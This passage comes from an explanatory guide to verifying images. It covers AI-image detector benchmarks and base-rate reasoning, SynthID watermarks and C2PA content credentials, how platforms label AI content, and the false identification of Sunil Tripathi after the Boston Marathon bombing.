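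Sceptics replied with a screenshot in which Hive, a commercial detector, rated the café video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Chopra notes that other tools gave the opposite result. IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?* (2026) reproduced a post giving a new Netanyahu video a score of 78.9% from an unnamed tool.

Checking the scene worked better. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) matched the beams and shelves in the café video to a video of the café's interior that a design studio had posted in September 2025. The café also published its own pictures of the visit. Sceptics had read the date on a screen at the counter as 2024, but researchers at Northwestern University found that the date was in 2026. The researchers' own analysis of whether the videos were AI-made gave mixed results, while GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company, found no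 signs of AI in the café video's sound or pictures.

The fact-checkers at BOOM sent the video to WITNESS, a human rights organisation that runs a rapid-response service for suspected deepfakes. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that three independent expert teams ran lip-sync, face-swap, motion and pixel tests, and none found significant evidence of manipulation. Some tools flagged oddities around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They thought the blurred background and smooth skin probably came from a phone's portrait mode. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) offer another explanation in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, an audit for NewsGuard, which monitors misinformation. They suspect that a filter or light edit slightly blurred the background and led to the Hive score. Hive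 did not answer their questions, so the cause of the score is unconfirmed.

The café's photographs are stronger evidence than any of the scores, including the favourable ones, because they came from someone else's camera and anyone could compare them with the video. The older footage of the interior is weaker evidence on its own, because an AI video can be set in a real place.

Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, told BOOM that showing an official government video to be AI-made takes far more proof than showing the same of a random TikTok clip. If, for illustration, one in every thousand such official videos were an AI fabrication, then by the odds rule a Hive score with a likelihood ratio of 31 would raise the probability that the video was fabricated from 0.1% to about 3%. People who shared the score as proof of Netanyahu's death had ignored how unlikely the claim was to begin with.

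### A test on pictures that circulated as evidence

Detector makers often advertise accuracy above 95%, and some of that accuracy comes from easy tests. Pandey found that width alone is enough to classify almost every image in one popular benchmark, Chameleon. All of its genuine images are 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated images is.

Yu and colleagues built WildAIGC-Bench (October 2026) from pictures that people had shared in connection with events and claims. Language models searched news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media on a schedule and drafted a label for each candidate. Human reviewers then looked for evidence about that particular image, such as a creator's admission, the original photograph, a published investigation or a watermark reported by a fact-checker. The team did not choose pictures with a detector, which would have selected the fakes that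 detectors can already find.

The collection has 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The researchers ran 24 detectors on it. Ten are visual detectors, including trace-based programs and classifiers built on general vision models. The other 14 are multimodal language models, six of them specialised for forensics.

| Family | Detectors | AI images caught | Genuine photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
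|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors | 10 | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Forensic language models | 6 | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| General-purpose language models | 8 | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |

The best result was 79.2%, from Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash. All ten visual detectors scored lower on this test than their average across eight older benchmarks, some of them much lower. PE-518, which Yu and colleagues built on a general vision model, averaged 95.0% on the older tests and 60.6% here. For 222 of the 600 AI images (37%), at least three quarters of all the detectors judged the image real. One image that most detectors in every family missed shows an invented tower near the Taipei 101 skyscraper.

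The general-purpose models can also read the text and labels around a picture. Yu and colleagues tested 126 of the AI images both as full posts and cropped to the picture alone. With the cropped versions, these models' detection rate was 12.8 percentage points lower on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol fell from 62% to 34%. The drop was largest, about 45 points, on the 12 posts where cropping removed both the text of the claim and a label or mark of AI generation. The table uses the cropped pictures, so captions do not explain these models' lead there. But when someone pastes a whole screenshot into a chatbot, the verdict may rest on the caption. Running both the screenshot and the cropped picture and reading the two explanations takes a minute.

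Some features of the benchmark probably make these results too favourable. All the fakes had already been exposed, 131 of them taken from the fact-checking site Lead Stories, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have encountered some of them before. More than half of the genuine photographs came from the websites of ABC in Australia and ABC News in the United States. These are clean professional files, and a phone picture that has passed through several apps may trigger more false positives. On the other hand, the language models ran with extended reasoning off or at a low setting and were given only the image and a prompt. A newer model with web access might do better.

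### Small changes to genuine photographs

Detectors have particular trouble when someone alters part of a genuine photograph, because nearly all of the picture is still real. WildAIGC-Bench pairs 20 edited images with their original photographs. A detector succeeds on a pair only if it passes the original as real and flags the edit. In 17 of the 20 pairs, most detectors passed both images. Gemini did best, getting 8 pairs right, and PE-518 got none.

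In one pair of images, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a storefront and, according to a Chinese newspaper, submitted the result as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors handled the pair correctly. In another case, someone had inserted a bus into a real scene of a Mumbai flyover so that it seemed stuck where the lanes narrow, and 20 of the 24 detectors failed to flag it.

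AI "enhancement" is even harder to detect. Lead Stories examined a low-resolution recording that someone had sharpened with AI, which added clear details of faces and clothing that the original did not capture. All but one of the detectors classified the result as real. The event was in a sense real, but the faces were partly invented, so the picture was useless for identifying anybody.

If a search finds the original, comparing the file with it settles cases like these quickly. Until then, a pass from a detector is very weak evidence that nobody has removed a car or added a flag.

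### Genuine photographs that fail the test

In October 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel, the Israeli government's official account posted a photograph of what it said was the burnt corpse of a baby. A free detector labelled the picture AI-generated, and people used the result to dismiss it. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that it showed no signs of being AI-generated (*AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*). The photograph appeared amid claims that Hamas had beheaded 40 babies, for which nobody had published evidence and which the White House had withdrawn. Correctly determining whether the photograph was AI-generated would not have shown whether those claims were true.

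Detectors were already known to misclassify some genuine photographs. Earlier that year, Bellingcat's *Testing AI or Not* evaluated one free tool on 100 real and 100 AI-generated images. The tool caught every AI image in its original format, but it also flagged six of 20 photographs from a Canadian competition as AI-generated, most of them very sharp and brightly coloured.

Blachez and colleagues ran a similar test on war photographs in April and May 2026. They took 15 genuine pictures related to the Iran war from sources such as Reuters, the Associated Press, *The New York Times* and Google Earth, and ran them through the free or cheapest versions of five tools, counting any score of 50% or more as a verdict that the picture was AI-generated. ScamAI wrongly flagged six of the 15 pictures, ZeroGPT flagged three, and AI or Not flagged one. Hive and Sightengine flagged none. The false positive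 rate across all 75 verdicts was 13.3%.

Fifteen pictures are too few to rank the tools with confidence. ScamAI's six errors are compatible with a true error rate from about 20% to 64%. A tool that misjudges 18% of such pictures would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 15 right. Hive made no errors on these pictures, yet it gave the café video 96.9%.

The audit also shows that the tools measure different things. Blachez and colleagues used an AI tool to make two altered versions of each photograph, one with improved lighting and a blurred background, and one with a changed meaning, such as a missile hitting a ship. ScamAI labelled 93% of the lightly retouched pictures as AI, while Hive and Sightengine labelled 27%. AI or Not caught all 15 pictures whose meaning had been changed, but Sightengine caught only five. Sightengine's founder said its basic model is meant for images that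 are wholly generated or heavily edited. ScamAI's co-founder said the company treats any AI filter as manipulation.

At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images, including retouched and altered ones. Some of the disagreement comes from errors and some from different definitions of "AI-generated". A user who sees only "AI-generated: 93%" cannot tell whether the tool detected an invented scene or a phone's portrait filter.

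### What a verdict is worth

A checker can use the odds rule to turn benchmark results into the probability that a flagged picture is AI-made. If 10% of the pictures in a queue are AI-made, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 60% of the AI images in WildAIGC-Bench and flagged 1.57% of the genuine ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 60/1.57, or about 38. The posterior odds are 38 to 9, a probability of about 81%.

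FakeVLM, one of the forensic language models, caught more of the AI images (66.5%) but also flagged 49.5% of the genuine photographs. Comparing the two detectors only on how many fakes they catch would therefore favor the wrong one. FakeVLM's likelihood ratio is only 1.34, so a flag raises the probability that an image is AI-generated from 10% to about 13%.

A verdict of "real" needs the same treatment. Gemini passed 40% of the AI images and 98.43% of the genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.41 for AI. At a 10% base rate, a picture that it passes still has about a 4% chance of being AI-made. If half the pictures in the queue are AI-made, the chance is about 29%. This table gives the probability that a picture is AI-made after each verdict:

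| Detector and verdict | 10% base rate | 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash: fake | 81% | 97% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash: real | 4% | 29% |
| PE-518: fake | 60% | 93% |
| PE-518: real | 8% | 44% |
| FakeVLM: fake | 13% | 57% |
| FakeVLM: real | 7% | 40% |

PE-518 raises few false alarms but misses more than three quarters of the fakes. If a file has a 10% chance of being fake, a pass from PE-518 lowers that chance only to 8%, so a pass is hardly worth reporting.

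Detectors with the same overall accuracy can differ widely in how often they flag genuine images. In the test on faces, Singh and colleagues found that the best version of AIDE and their combined system were each right 94.7% of the time, but AIDE flagged 0.7% of the genuine faces and the combined system flagged 6.6%. If 1% of the images were AI-made, 57% of the images AIDE flagged would be AI-made, compared with 13% of those the combined system flagged.

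These calculations depend on the accuracy of the rates used. Gemini's false positive rate is estimated from only ten errors among 638 photographs. If the true rate for compressed phone pictures were 3%, the likelihood ratio would fall to 20, and a flagged picture at a 10% base rate would have a 69% chance of being AI-made.

The two base rates in the table are also guesses. AFP's proportion of a fifth to a quarter, like Full Fact's count, covers only false posts, and the share among all pictures in circulation is probably lower. But somebody already doubts most of the pictures that reach a fact-checker, so a 50% base rate is not absurd for some of them.

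### Compression, and second opinions

Each time an app shrinks a picture or saves it again as a JPEG, it discards fine detail that people barely notice but that holds much of the evidence detectors use. In Pandey's tests, one resize followed by a JPEG save, or a mild blur, lowered the catch rate of trace-based detectors by 19 to 27 percentage points. The drop was at most 8 points for a detector that relied on general image features. When Bellingcat reduced ten of its Midjourney pictures to between 300 and 500 kilobytes, AI or Not labeled seven as real, including all the photorealistic ones, although it had caught all ten before.

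A genuine photograph that has lost detail can also look generated. The decoders in image generators tend to smooth a picture slightly, so a detector may learn to treat smoothness as a sign of AI. To prevent this, Pandey included blurred genuine photographs in the detector's training data. When they were left out, false alarms on degraded photographs rose to between 13% and 40%.

Singh and colleagues found that the faces their system got wrong were more heavily compressed than the rest, at a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel against 0.36. They also found a flaw in their data. Among the files they checked, every genuine face had one set of JPEG settings and every AI face another, so a program could have separated them by the settings alone. On a second collection of 80 screenshots, none of the detectors did measurably better than chance. That may be because the screenshots had removed the difference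 in compression or because the pictures came from unfamiliar generators, and 80 images are too few to conclude much more. Either way, the advice for checkers is to test the earliest and largest copy available, and never a screenshot if the file itself exists.

When several detectors all judge an image to be real, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears, because detectors tend to miss the same fakes. Each of the eight general-purpose language models in WildAIGC-Bench missed between 39% and 63% of the AI images. If those misses had been unrelated, all eight models would have missed the same one or two images out of 600, but they all missed the same 89.

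Shared design makes this worse. Singh and colleagues treated three versions of AIDE as separate detectors in their system, and two of those versions disagreed less than any other pair. All three failed on oddly shaped images because they prepared images in the same way. They found that requiring scores from at least two different designs would have prevented the false 99.85%.

Suppose that Gemini and Kimi both flag a picture at a 10% base rate. On the benchmark, a flag from Kimi had a likelihood ratio of about 18. Multiplying this by Gemini's ratio gives about 700 and a probability of nearly 99%, but multiplication is valid only if the models' errors are independent. If Kimi made the same mistakes as Gemini, the second flag would add nothing and the probability would stay at 81%. The actual probability is somewhere between these two figures, and a checker has no easy way to find out where.

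Running a picture through one tool after another until something flags it increases the risk of a false alarm. Singh and colleagues tested the equivalent rule, in which the highest score decides, and accuracy on the faces dropped from 94.7% to 71.9% because the rule repeated every false alarm from the detector most prone to them. In WildAIGC-Bench, adding a visual detector to a general-purpose model and accepting a flag from either typically caught 9.4 percentage points more of the fakes but also flagged 9.0 points more of the genuine photographs.

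A second detector of a different design can still help. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 AI images that all ten visual detectors missed. A flag from such a tool is a reason to examine the picture more closely, preferably without using a detector.

### Error level analysis and the MH17 images

Investigators used software to look for altered pictures long before AI generators existed, and a 2015 dispute shows how technical-looking output can lead investigators to overstate their findings. A missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014. Four days later, Russia's defence ministry presented satellite photographs as evidence against Ukraine, including some that seemed to show Ukrainian Buk missile launchers away from their base. On 31 May 2015, Bellingcat (2015) announced that its forensic analysis of two of the photographs "clearly and undoubtedly" proved that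 their dates were false.

DW's *Fake MH17 satellite pics* explained that part of the case against the pictures came from comparing features of the fields with other images. The rest came from error level analysis. A JPEG loses some detail every time someone saves it, so the analyst saves the picture again at a known quality and maps how much each region changes. A patch pasted in from another file may change by a different amount from its surroundings.

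Untouched pictures also show such differences, because smooth clouds and detailed fields compress differently. A person has to judge whether the contrast comes from editing or from the scene. Bellingcat argued that clouds could not account for what it saw in one picture. For the other, it concluded "with a high degree of probability" that someone had modified certain areas.

Jens Kriese, an image forensics expert, told *Der Spiegel* that this was like "reading tea leaves". He also objected to Bellingcat's use of metadata showing that the files had passed through Photoshop. The Russians had to use some program to prepare the images for a presentation, he argued, so a trace of Photoshop did not prove manipulation. Sputnik (2015), a Russian state outlet with an interest in the matter, publicised the interview. Neal Krawetz, who ran the website Bellingcat had used for the analysis, also rejected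 Bellingcat's conclusions, according to an anonymous German blog post, *Betreiber von distanziert sich von Bellingcats Analyse* (2015).

*Der Spiegel* had reported Bellingcat's findings as fact. According to Sputnik, Florian Harms, editor-in-chief of its website, then said that the headline "How Russia manipulated the MH17 evidence" and a sentence stating that Bellingcat's experts had exposed a Russian picture as fake should have been in the conditional. He said the wording had gone further than the evidence then allowed, but did not say the findings were wrong.

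Better evidence arrived within weeks, after Bellingcat used donations to buy imagery of 25 square kilometres from the satellite company DigitalGlobe, according to Kyiv Post's *Bellingcat* (2015). One picture showed a site that also appeared in the Russian images. In its June report, Bellingcat (2015) calculated that the DigitalGlobe picture was taken within 36 minutes of the time printed on the Russian one, whichever of two possible time zones the ministry had used. Bellingcat (2015) concluded that only false dating could explain the differences between the pictures and that the Russian images were at least a month old.

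Later, researchers at the James Martin Center in California examined the images with a professional forensic program called Tungstene (StopFake). Eliot Higgins told RFE/RL that the analysis showed heavy editing, including added clouds and Buk launchers (report carried by the Ukrainian human rights group KHPG). This supports the original accusation, but again depends on an expert's reading of software output, and Bellingcat had invited the expert. The comparison with DigitalGlobe's imagery is more convincing, because the company's satellite had photographed the same ground on the same day and anyone could buy the picture and check.

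## Reading watermarks and signed metadata

The detectors described so far look for traces that image generators leave by accident. AI companies and camera makers have also begun to put signals into files on purpose. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that a matching program can find. Content credentials are a signed record, stored in the file, of how the file was made and edited. A checker can read either in under a minute. If a signal is present, it is much better evidence than a detector's score, but only about which tool or device handled the file.

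### How a watermark gets into a picture and out again

Google's SynthID marks an image after the generator has finished it. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks that Google DeepMind trained for the purpose. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a copy with changes too slight to notice. The decoder takes any picture and calculates whether it carries the mark. In training, the developers looked for an encoder *f* and a decoder *g* that made this penalty as small as possible, averaged over many pictures *x*:

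ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), with *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

The first term penalizes missing a mark, and the second penalizes finding one that isn't there. τ is a random everyday change such as compression, so the decoder has to learn to find the mark in damaged copies. *d* measures how different the marked copy looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference the developers allow. A fainter mark is harder to see but more likely to be lost. SynthID can also hide a short message, called the payload, so one system can serve many models and companies.

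After training, the developers set the decoder's threshold to get the false positive rate they want. Gowal and colleagues used 0.1% when they compared the version for partner companies with rival systems. Suppose the public tools work at that rate, 10% of the pictures in a queue are AI-made, 30% of those come from a generator whose mark the checker can read, and the decoder finds 95% of those marks. A detected mark has a likelihood ratio of about 285 and raises the probability that a picture is AI-made from 10% to 97%. A missing mark lowers it only to about 7%, because most of the AI-made pictures have no mark the checker can read.

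That strength is useful in the first hours of an event. On 3 January 2026, a sharp picture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, being escorted to an aircraft spread around the world. EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* (2026) describes how broadcasters in its network used SynthID to expose the picture as AI-generated hours before the White House released a real one.

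Gowal and colleagues counted over ten billion images and video frames marked with Google's SynthID watermark in October 2025. By May 2026 Google put the total at more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026). OpenAI began adding the mark to its own images that month. But Gemini detects only the marks on Google's output, so anyone verifying a file also has to run it through OpenAI's separate tool. Meta uses a different watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's checker covers only the AI tools of its parent company, ByteDance.

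How well a watermark survives depends on what people do to the picture. In July 2026 SynthID exposed a fake hospital photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell, even after people had screenshotted it and shared it across platforms (The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*). EBU Spotlight (2026) found that SynthID's detector failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image, and notes that Reuters found Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. People also try to remove watermarks deliberately, and Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, looked for official detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

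### The chatbot in between

Most people check for a SynthID watermark by uploading a file to Gemini and asking about it. The chatbot calls the decoder and then writes a reply, which can introduce mistakes.

On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) recounts that Gemini first reported SynthID markers in the White House version, a result the outlet published. Hours later Gemini called the same file an authentic photograph, without mentioning SynthID. In a third test it replied that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI. Google could not reproduce the first answer, and outsiders had no way to tell which answer was wrong. Anyone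 could still see that the picture had been altered by comparing it with Noem's.

In July Maarten Schenk, a co-founder of Lead Stories, found a more consistent fault (Schenk, 2026, *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*). Schenk uploaded a real photograph and an AI image to the same chat, in both orders, and did the same with videos. Each time, Gemini repeated its result for the first file when asked about the second. A checker who worked through a queue in one chat would have got false positives and false negatives without warning. Google had fixed the fault by 16 July. Opening a new chat for each file is still an easy precaution, and so is saving the reply, since The Intercept had not kept the wording of its first prompt.

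Gemini also adds its own comments to watermark results. When asked about a supposed photograph of the body of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, it reported a SynthID watermark and said that a hand in the image had six fingers. Schenk (2026), in *AI Photo Of Khamenei Body Pulled From Rubble By Rescue Workers*, counted five. The watermark result came from a decoder with a controlled error rate, but the remark about fingers was a language model's opinion, so a reporter should quote only the watermark result.

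### What a detected mark proves

Full Fact asked Google about an image that the company's search tool had labelled "made with Google AI". A spokesperson replied that a SynthID watermark meant someone had generated or modified the image with AI, but that it was "not possible to confirm how or to what degree".

 

Several fakes from the first days of the Iran war carried the mark. One was a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag that Iran's embassy in Austria published after the Minab strike. EBU Spotlight credits the Spanish broadcaster RTVE with the check. Another was the Khamenei picture, which an X account posted on 1 March as an Iranian release. In *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, a check for the Australian agency AAP, Summers (2026) treated the mark as confirmation that the picture was fake. Schenk wrote that AI had generated it "in whole or in part" and looked for more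 evidence, noting that the rescue workers in the picture ignore the body and that an image search limited to Iranian websites found no copy. Khamenei's death itself was real, and Iranian state media had announced it.

Summers also examined a satellite image that supposedly showed a wrecked American radar at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. Someone had taken a Google Maps view of a different American base, in Bahrain, and added damage with Google's AI. But genuine satellite images showed damage at the Bahrain base, and Al Jazeera reported that two missiles had hit Al Udeid, so the mark on the fake image was not proof that either base was unharmed.

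### Genuine pictures that carry an AI mark

Like the sharpened portrait of the downed pilot in Kuwait, which showed an apparently real scene, a viral picture of a huge blaze near Erbil airport in Iraq carried SynthID. It spread after Iranian strikes targeted the area on 1 March. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026), in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war*, detected the watermark and also found the original, which showed the same scene with a much smaller fire and less smoke. BOOM had checked what appears to be the same picture, got 88.4% from Hive and a SynthID match from Gemini, and called it synthetically created. That verdict was fair for the file, but a reader could easily have concluded that there was no fire.

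The opposite mistake is to publish the enhanced copy as a record. In January 2026 federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis, and someone used AI to sharpen a grainy frame from a genuine video of the shooting. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) notes that the sharpening removed one agent's head and hands and merged a leg with a gun on the ground. Pretti was holding a phone, but some people who saw the sharpened version thought it was a weapon. Senator Dick Durbin displayed the altered frame on the Senate floor (AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026)). The cable channel MS NOW also aired an AI-edited portrait of Pretti that it had taken from the internet without noticing the edit, as PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets*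 (2026) reports.

Anyone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could exploit this confusion by asking Google's AI for a trivial edit and circulating the watermarked copy. Propagandists have already done something similar without a watermark. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to give an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital a third leg, and others shared the picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were fake. Alimardani and Rigot report that Tal Hagin traced the original, but the doctored version kept circulating.

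A detected mark is therefore a reason to look for an earlier, unmarked copy and compare the two. An unmarked copy is not necessarily the original, because heavy compression can destroy a watermark, and a blurred copy of an AI picture may look like its source. The copy's date helps establish whether it is the original, and footage from another camera helps more; AFP had both in the Kuwait case.

Sometimes other evidence shows that a picture is entirely AI-generated. The creator of a viral image of missiles over Tel Aviv in June 2025 had posted what appeared to be the prompt. A specialist may also learn more from a SynthID watermark than Gemini's users can. After an earthquake in eastern Afghanistan in August 2025, British news outlets published pictures that carried the watermark. Hany Farid examined it in more detail and judged that AI had most likely generated each entire image (Full Fact's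 *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets*).

### How a file gets its credentials

Content credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body under the Linux Foundation. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, gives the example of a photograph from a camera that supports the standard:

1. The camera calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone changed the data.
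2. It writes a set of statements, called assertions, that include the hash, details of the camera and a thumbnail.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against the matching certificate, but only the holder of the key can produce it.
4. It embeds the whole bundle, called a manifest, in the JPEG file.

An editing program that supports the C2PA standard keeps the old manifest and adds a new one with its own list of changes, hash and signature. A checker uploads the file to a validator, such as the free public one that C2PA recommends. The validator recalculates the hash, tests the signature and looks for the signer's certificate on C2PA's trust list. With a trusted time stamp, it can also confirm that the certificate was valid when the device signed.

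C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes a "valid" credential, which is intact, from a "trusted" one, whose signer is also on C2PA's trust list. C2PA froze an older, interim list on 1 January 2026, so an authentic picture from an early product may have a credential that is valid but not trusted.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | That company's AI generated or altered at least part of the file | Whether the scene is real, and how much AI changed |
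| No watermark found | Slightly lower odds that the company's AI made it | Whether another tool made it, or editing destroyed the mark |
| Credentials trusted | A listed product signed this file, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the scene was staged, and whether the caption is true |
| Credentials valid, signer not listed | Nobody has altered the file since someone signed it | Whether to believe the signer |
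| Credentials invalid | The file or its record failed a check | Whether the change affected the meaning |
| No credentials found | Almost nothing | Everything, including whether a platform removed them |

Even a trusted signature can mislead if the device that made it has a flaw. Nikon added signing to its Z6III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025. Within days, a photographer known as Horshack used the multiple-exposure function, which combines shots in one file, to get a genuine Nikon signature on an image that should not have had one (heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*). Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and later revoked every certificate it had issued.

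Revocation did not solve the problem immediately. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that cameras already holding a certificate could keep signing as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's cloud service. Online validators also kept accepting signatures from revoked cameras, although C2PA's software includes code to check for revocation. A checker who gets a "trusted" result for an extraordinary picture should still search for known faults in that camera model.

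### What platforms keep and show

Most checkers first see a picture on a social platform, which may have removed or ignored the credentials. *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with credentials to eight major platforms. All eight stripped the credentials from the file, and only YouTube added a warning, which it put in the clip's description, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

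For its October 2025 audit of the labels that users see, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105.

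Much of the loss comes from incompatible formats. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, explains that Meta puts its AI disclosure in an ordinary metadata field, while Google and OpenAI put theirs inside C2PA credentials. Instagram apparently reads the ordinary field and LinkedIn reads the credentials, so each misses disclosures in the other format. Pinterest reads both but could not interpret the more complex version that Google uses. In May 2026, Meta's Oversight Board (2026), which reviews the company's content decisions, expressed concern at reports that Meta labelled only some of its own AI tools' output.

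AI labels have also been applied to genuine photographs. In 2024 Meta began adding "Made with AI" to pictures whose metadata mentioned AI. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, objected that Instagram had applied the label to photographs he had not edited with AI (heise online's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated*). PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) reports that removing one speck of dust from a scanned film photograph with Adobe's Generative Fill triggered the label. Older retouching tools could have produced the same result without triggering it. The metadata correctly recorded the use of an AI tool, but Meta's wording implied that AI had made the whole picture.

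A checker should therefore ask the uploader for the original file, sent in a way that does not recompress it, and run the credential check on that.

### Signing pictures at the moment of capture

AI companies can mark only their own output, and a forger can choose a tool that adds no mark, so many people want cameras and phones to sign genuine photographs instead. Alimardani and Rigot argue that labelling fakes one at a time always comes too late, but that a record that carries its origin from the start could withstand a claim that it is fake. They want capture and editing tools to add credentials by default and platforms to stop removing them.

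The SalamPix affair is a good argument for requiring files signed by a camera. The Iranian agency's pictures went to the French agency Abaca Press, from there to several German picture agencies, and then to *Der Spiegel*. ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs. Baig and Kietzmann report that DW receives an average of 140,000 agency images a day. If Abaca had required signed files, an AI-generated street scene would have been much harder to sell.

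Such a rule is becoming practical for professionals. In May 2026, Canon began offering news organisations a signing system for two camera models, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026). Google's Pixel 10 phone signs every photograph taken with its camera app (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest.

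Most people who film an attack still use something else. Coverage is also inconsistent, which can mislead. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) found that Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added credentials only to pictures with AI edits. An ordinary photograph from those phones has no credentials, while a file straight from a Pixel 10's camera app should have them.

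C2PA's guidance nevertheless advises caution with files that lack credentials. Suppose 5% of genuine pictures reach a newsroom with camera credentials intact and no fakes do. A missing credential then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, which raises the probability that a picture is fake from 10% to about 10.5%. If half of genuine pictures arrived signed, the ratio would be 2 and the probability would rise to about 18%. As signing spreads, suspicion of unsigned files becomes more reasonable, and it falls on people with old phones and people who remove metadata to protect themselves.

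A signature that identified a phone or its owner could help the authorities find witnesses. During Iran's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained anyone with protest footage. Witnesses in Shiraz sent out photographs of blood on a pavement that showed only the ground, because raising the phone higher could have given them away. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, notes that C2PA's study of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech. The specification makes credentials optional and lets people redact some details, but a phone maker or platform could override that in practice.

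Apps such as ProofMode and Tella instead let witnesses encrypt their recordings and control the identifying data attached to them. That protects people better than automatic signing, provided they installed the app beforehand and a search of the phone does not reveal it. A newsroom that received the Shiraz pictures would have had no credentials to check and no landmarks to match, so it would have had to rely on what it knew about the sender.

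## Naming the people in a picture

The witnesses in Shiraz deliberately kept people out of their photographs, but most footage of an attack shows people, and viewers want their names within minutes. Naming someone involves two claims. One is that the person in the picture has a certain name, and the other is that the name belongs to a particular person whom others can find, telephone or threaten. Either claim can be wrong even when the picture is genuine and its place and date are correct, and detectors, watermarks and signatures do not test either one.

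### Sunil Tripathi and the Boston Marathon bombing

Two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people on 15 April 2013. Users of the discussion site Reddit and other forums began searching photographs of the crowd for suspects. GBH's *Social Media's Rush to Judgment in the Boston Bombings* (2013) describes how the *New York Post* then put two teenage runners on its front page under the headline "Bag Men". Neither was involved in the attack. According to The Daily Dot, an FBI spokesperson said such speculation was one reason the bureau released photographs of its real suspects on the evening of 18 April.

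Within hours, several people on Twitter decided that one of the men looked like Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University who had been missing since 16 March. A former classmate pointed out the likeness at 7:39 p.m., and a Reddit thread took up the idea. Tripathi was easy to compare with the FBI's grainy pictures because his family had spent weeks asking the public to look for him, and his photographs were already circulating. Many other young men might have matched just as well, but their photographs were not.

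In *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014) counted the tweets linking Sunil Tripathi to the bombing. Until 2 a.m. there were one to three a minute, most of them speculative. Then two users wrote that the Boston police had identified the suspects as "Mike Mulugeta" and Tripathi, and one of them cited the police scanner, which lets anyone listen to police radio. Between 2:40 and 3 a.m., the number of false tweets per ten minutes rose from 40 to 4,690.

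Some journalists passed on the name too. The Dish's *Suspects Identified* (2013) quotes a tweet from a BuzzFeed reporter: "Wow Reddit was right about the missing Brown student per the scanner." To this reporter, Reddit and the police seemed to have reached the same name independently. But International Business Times' *The Sunil Tripathi Saga Is Not A Lesson About Police Scanners* points out that the name never went out on the scanner. Whoever made up the claim that police had named him may have taken the name from the speculation that the claim then seemed to confirm.

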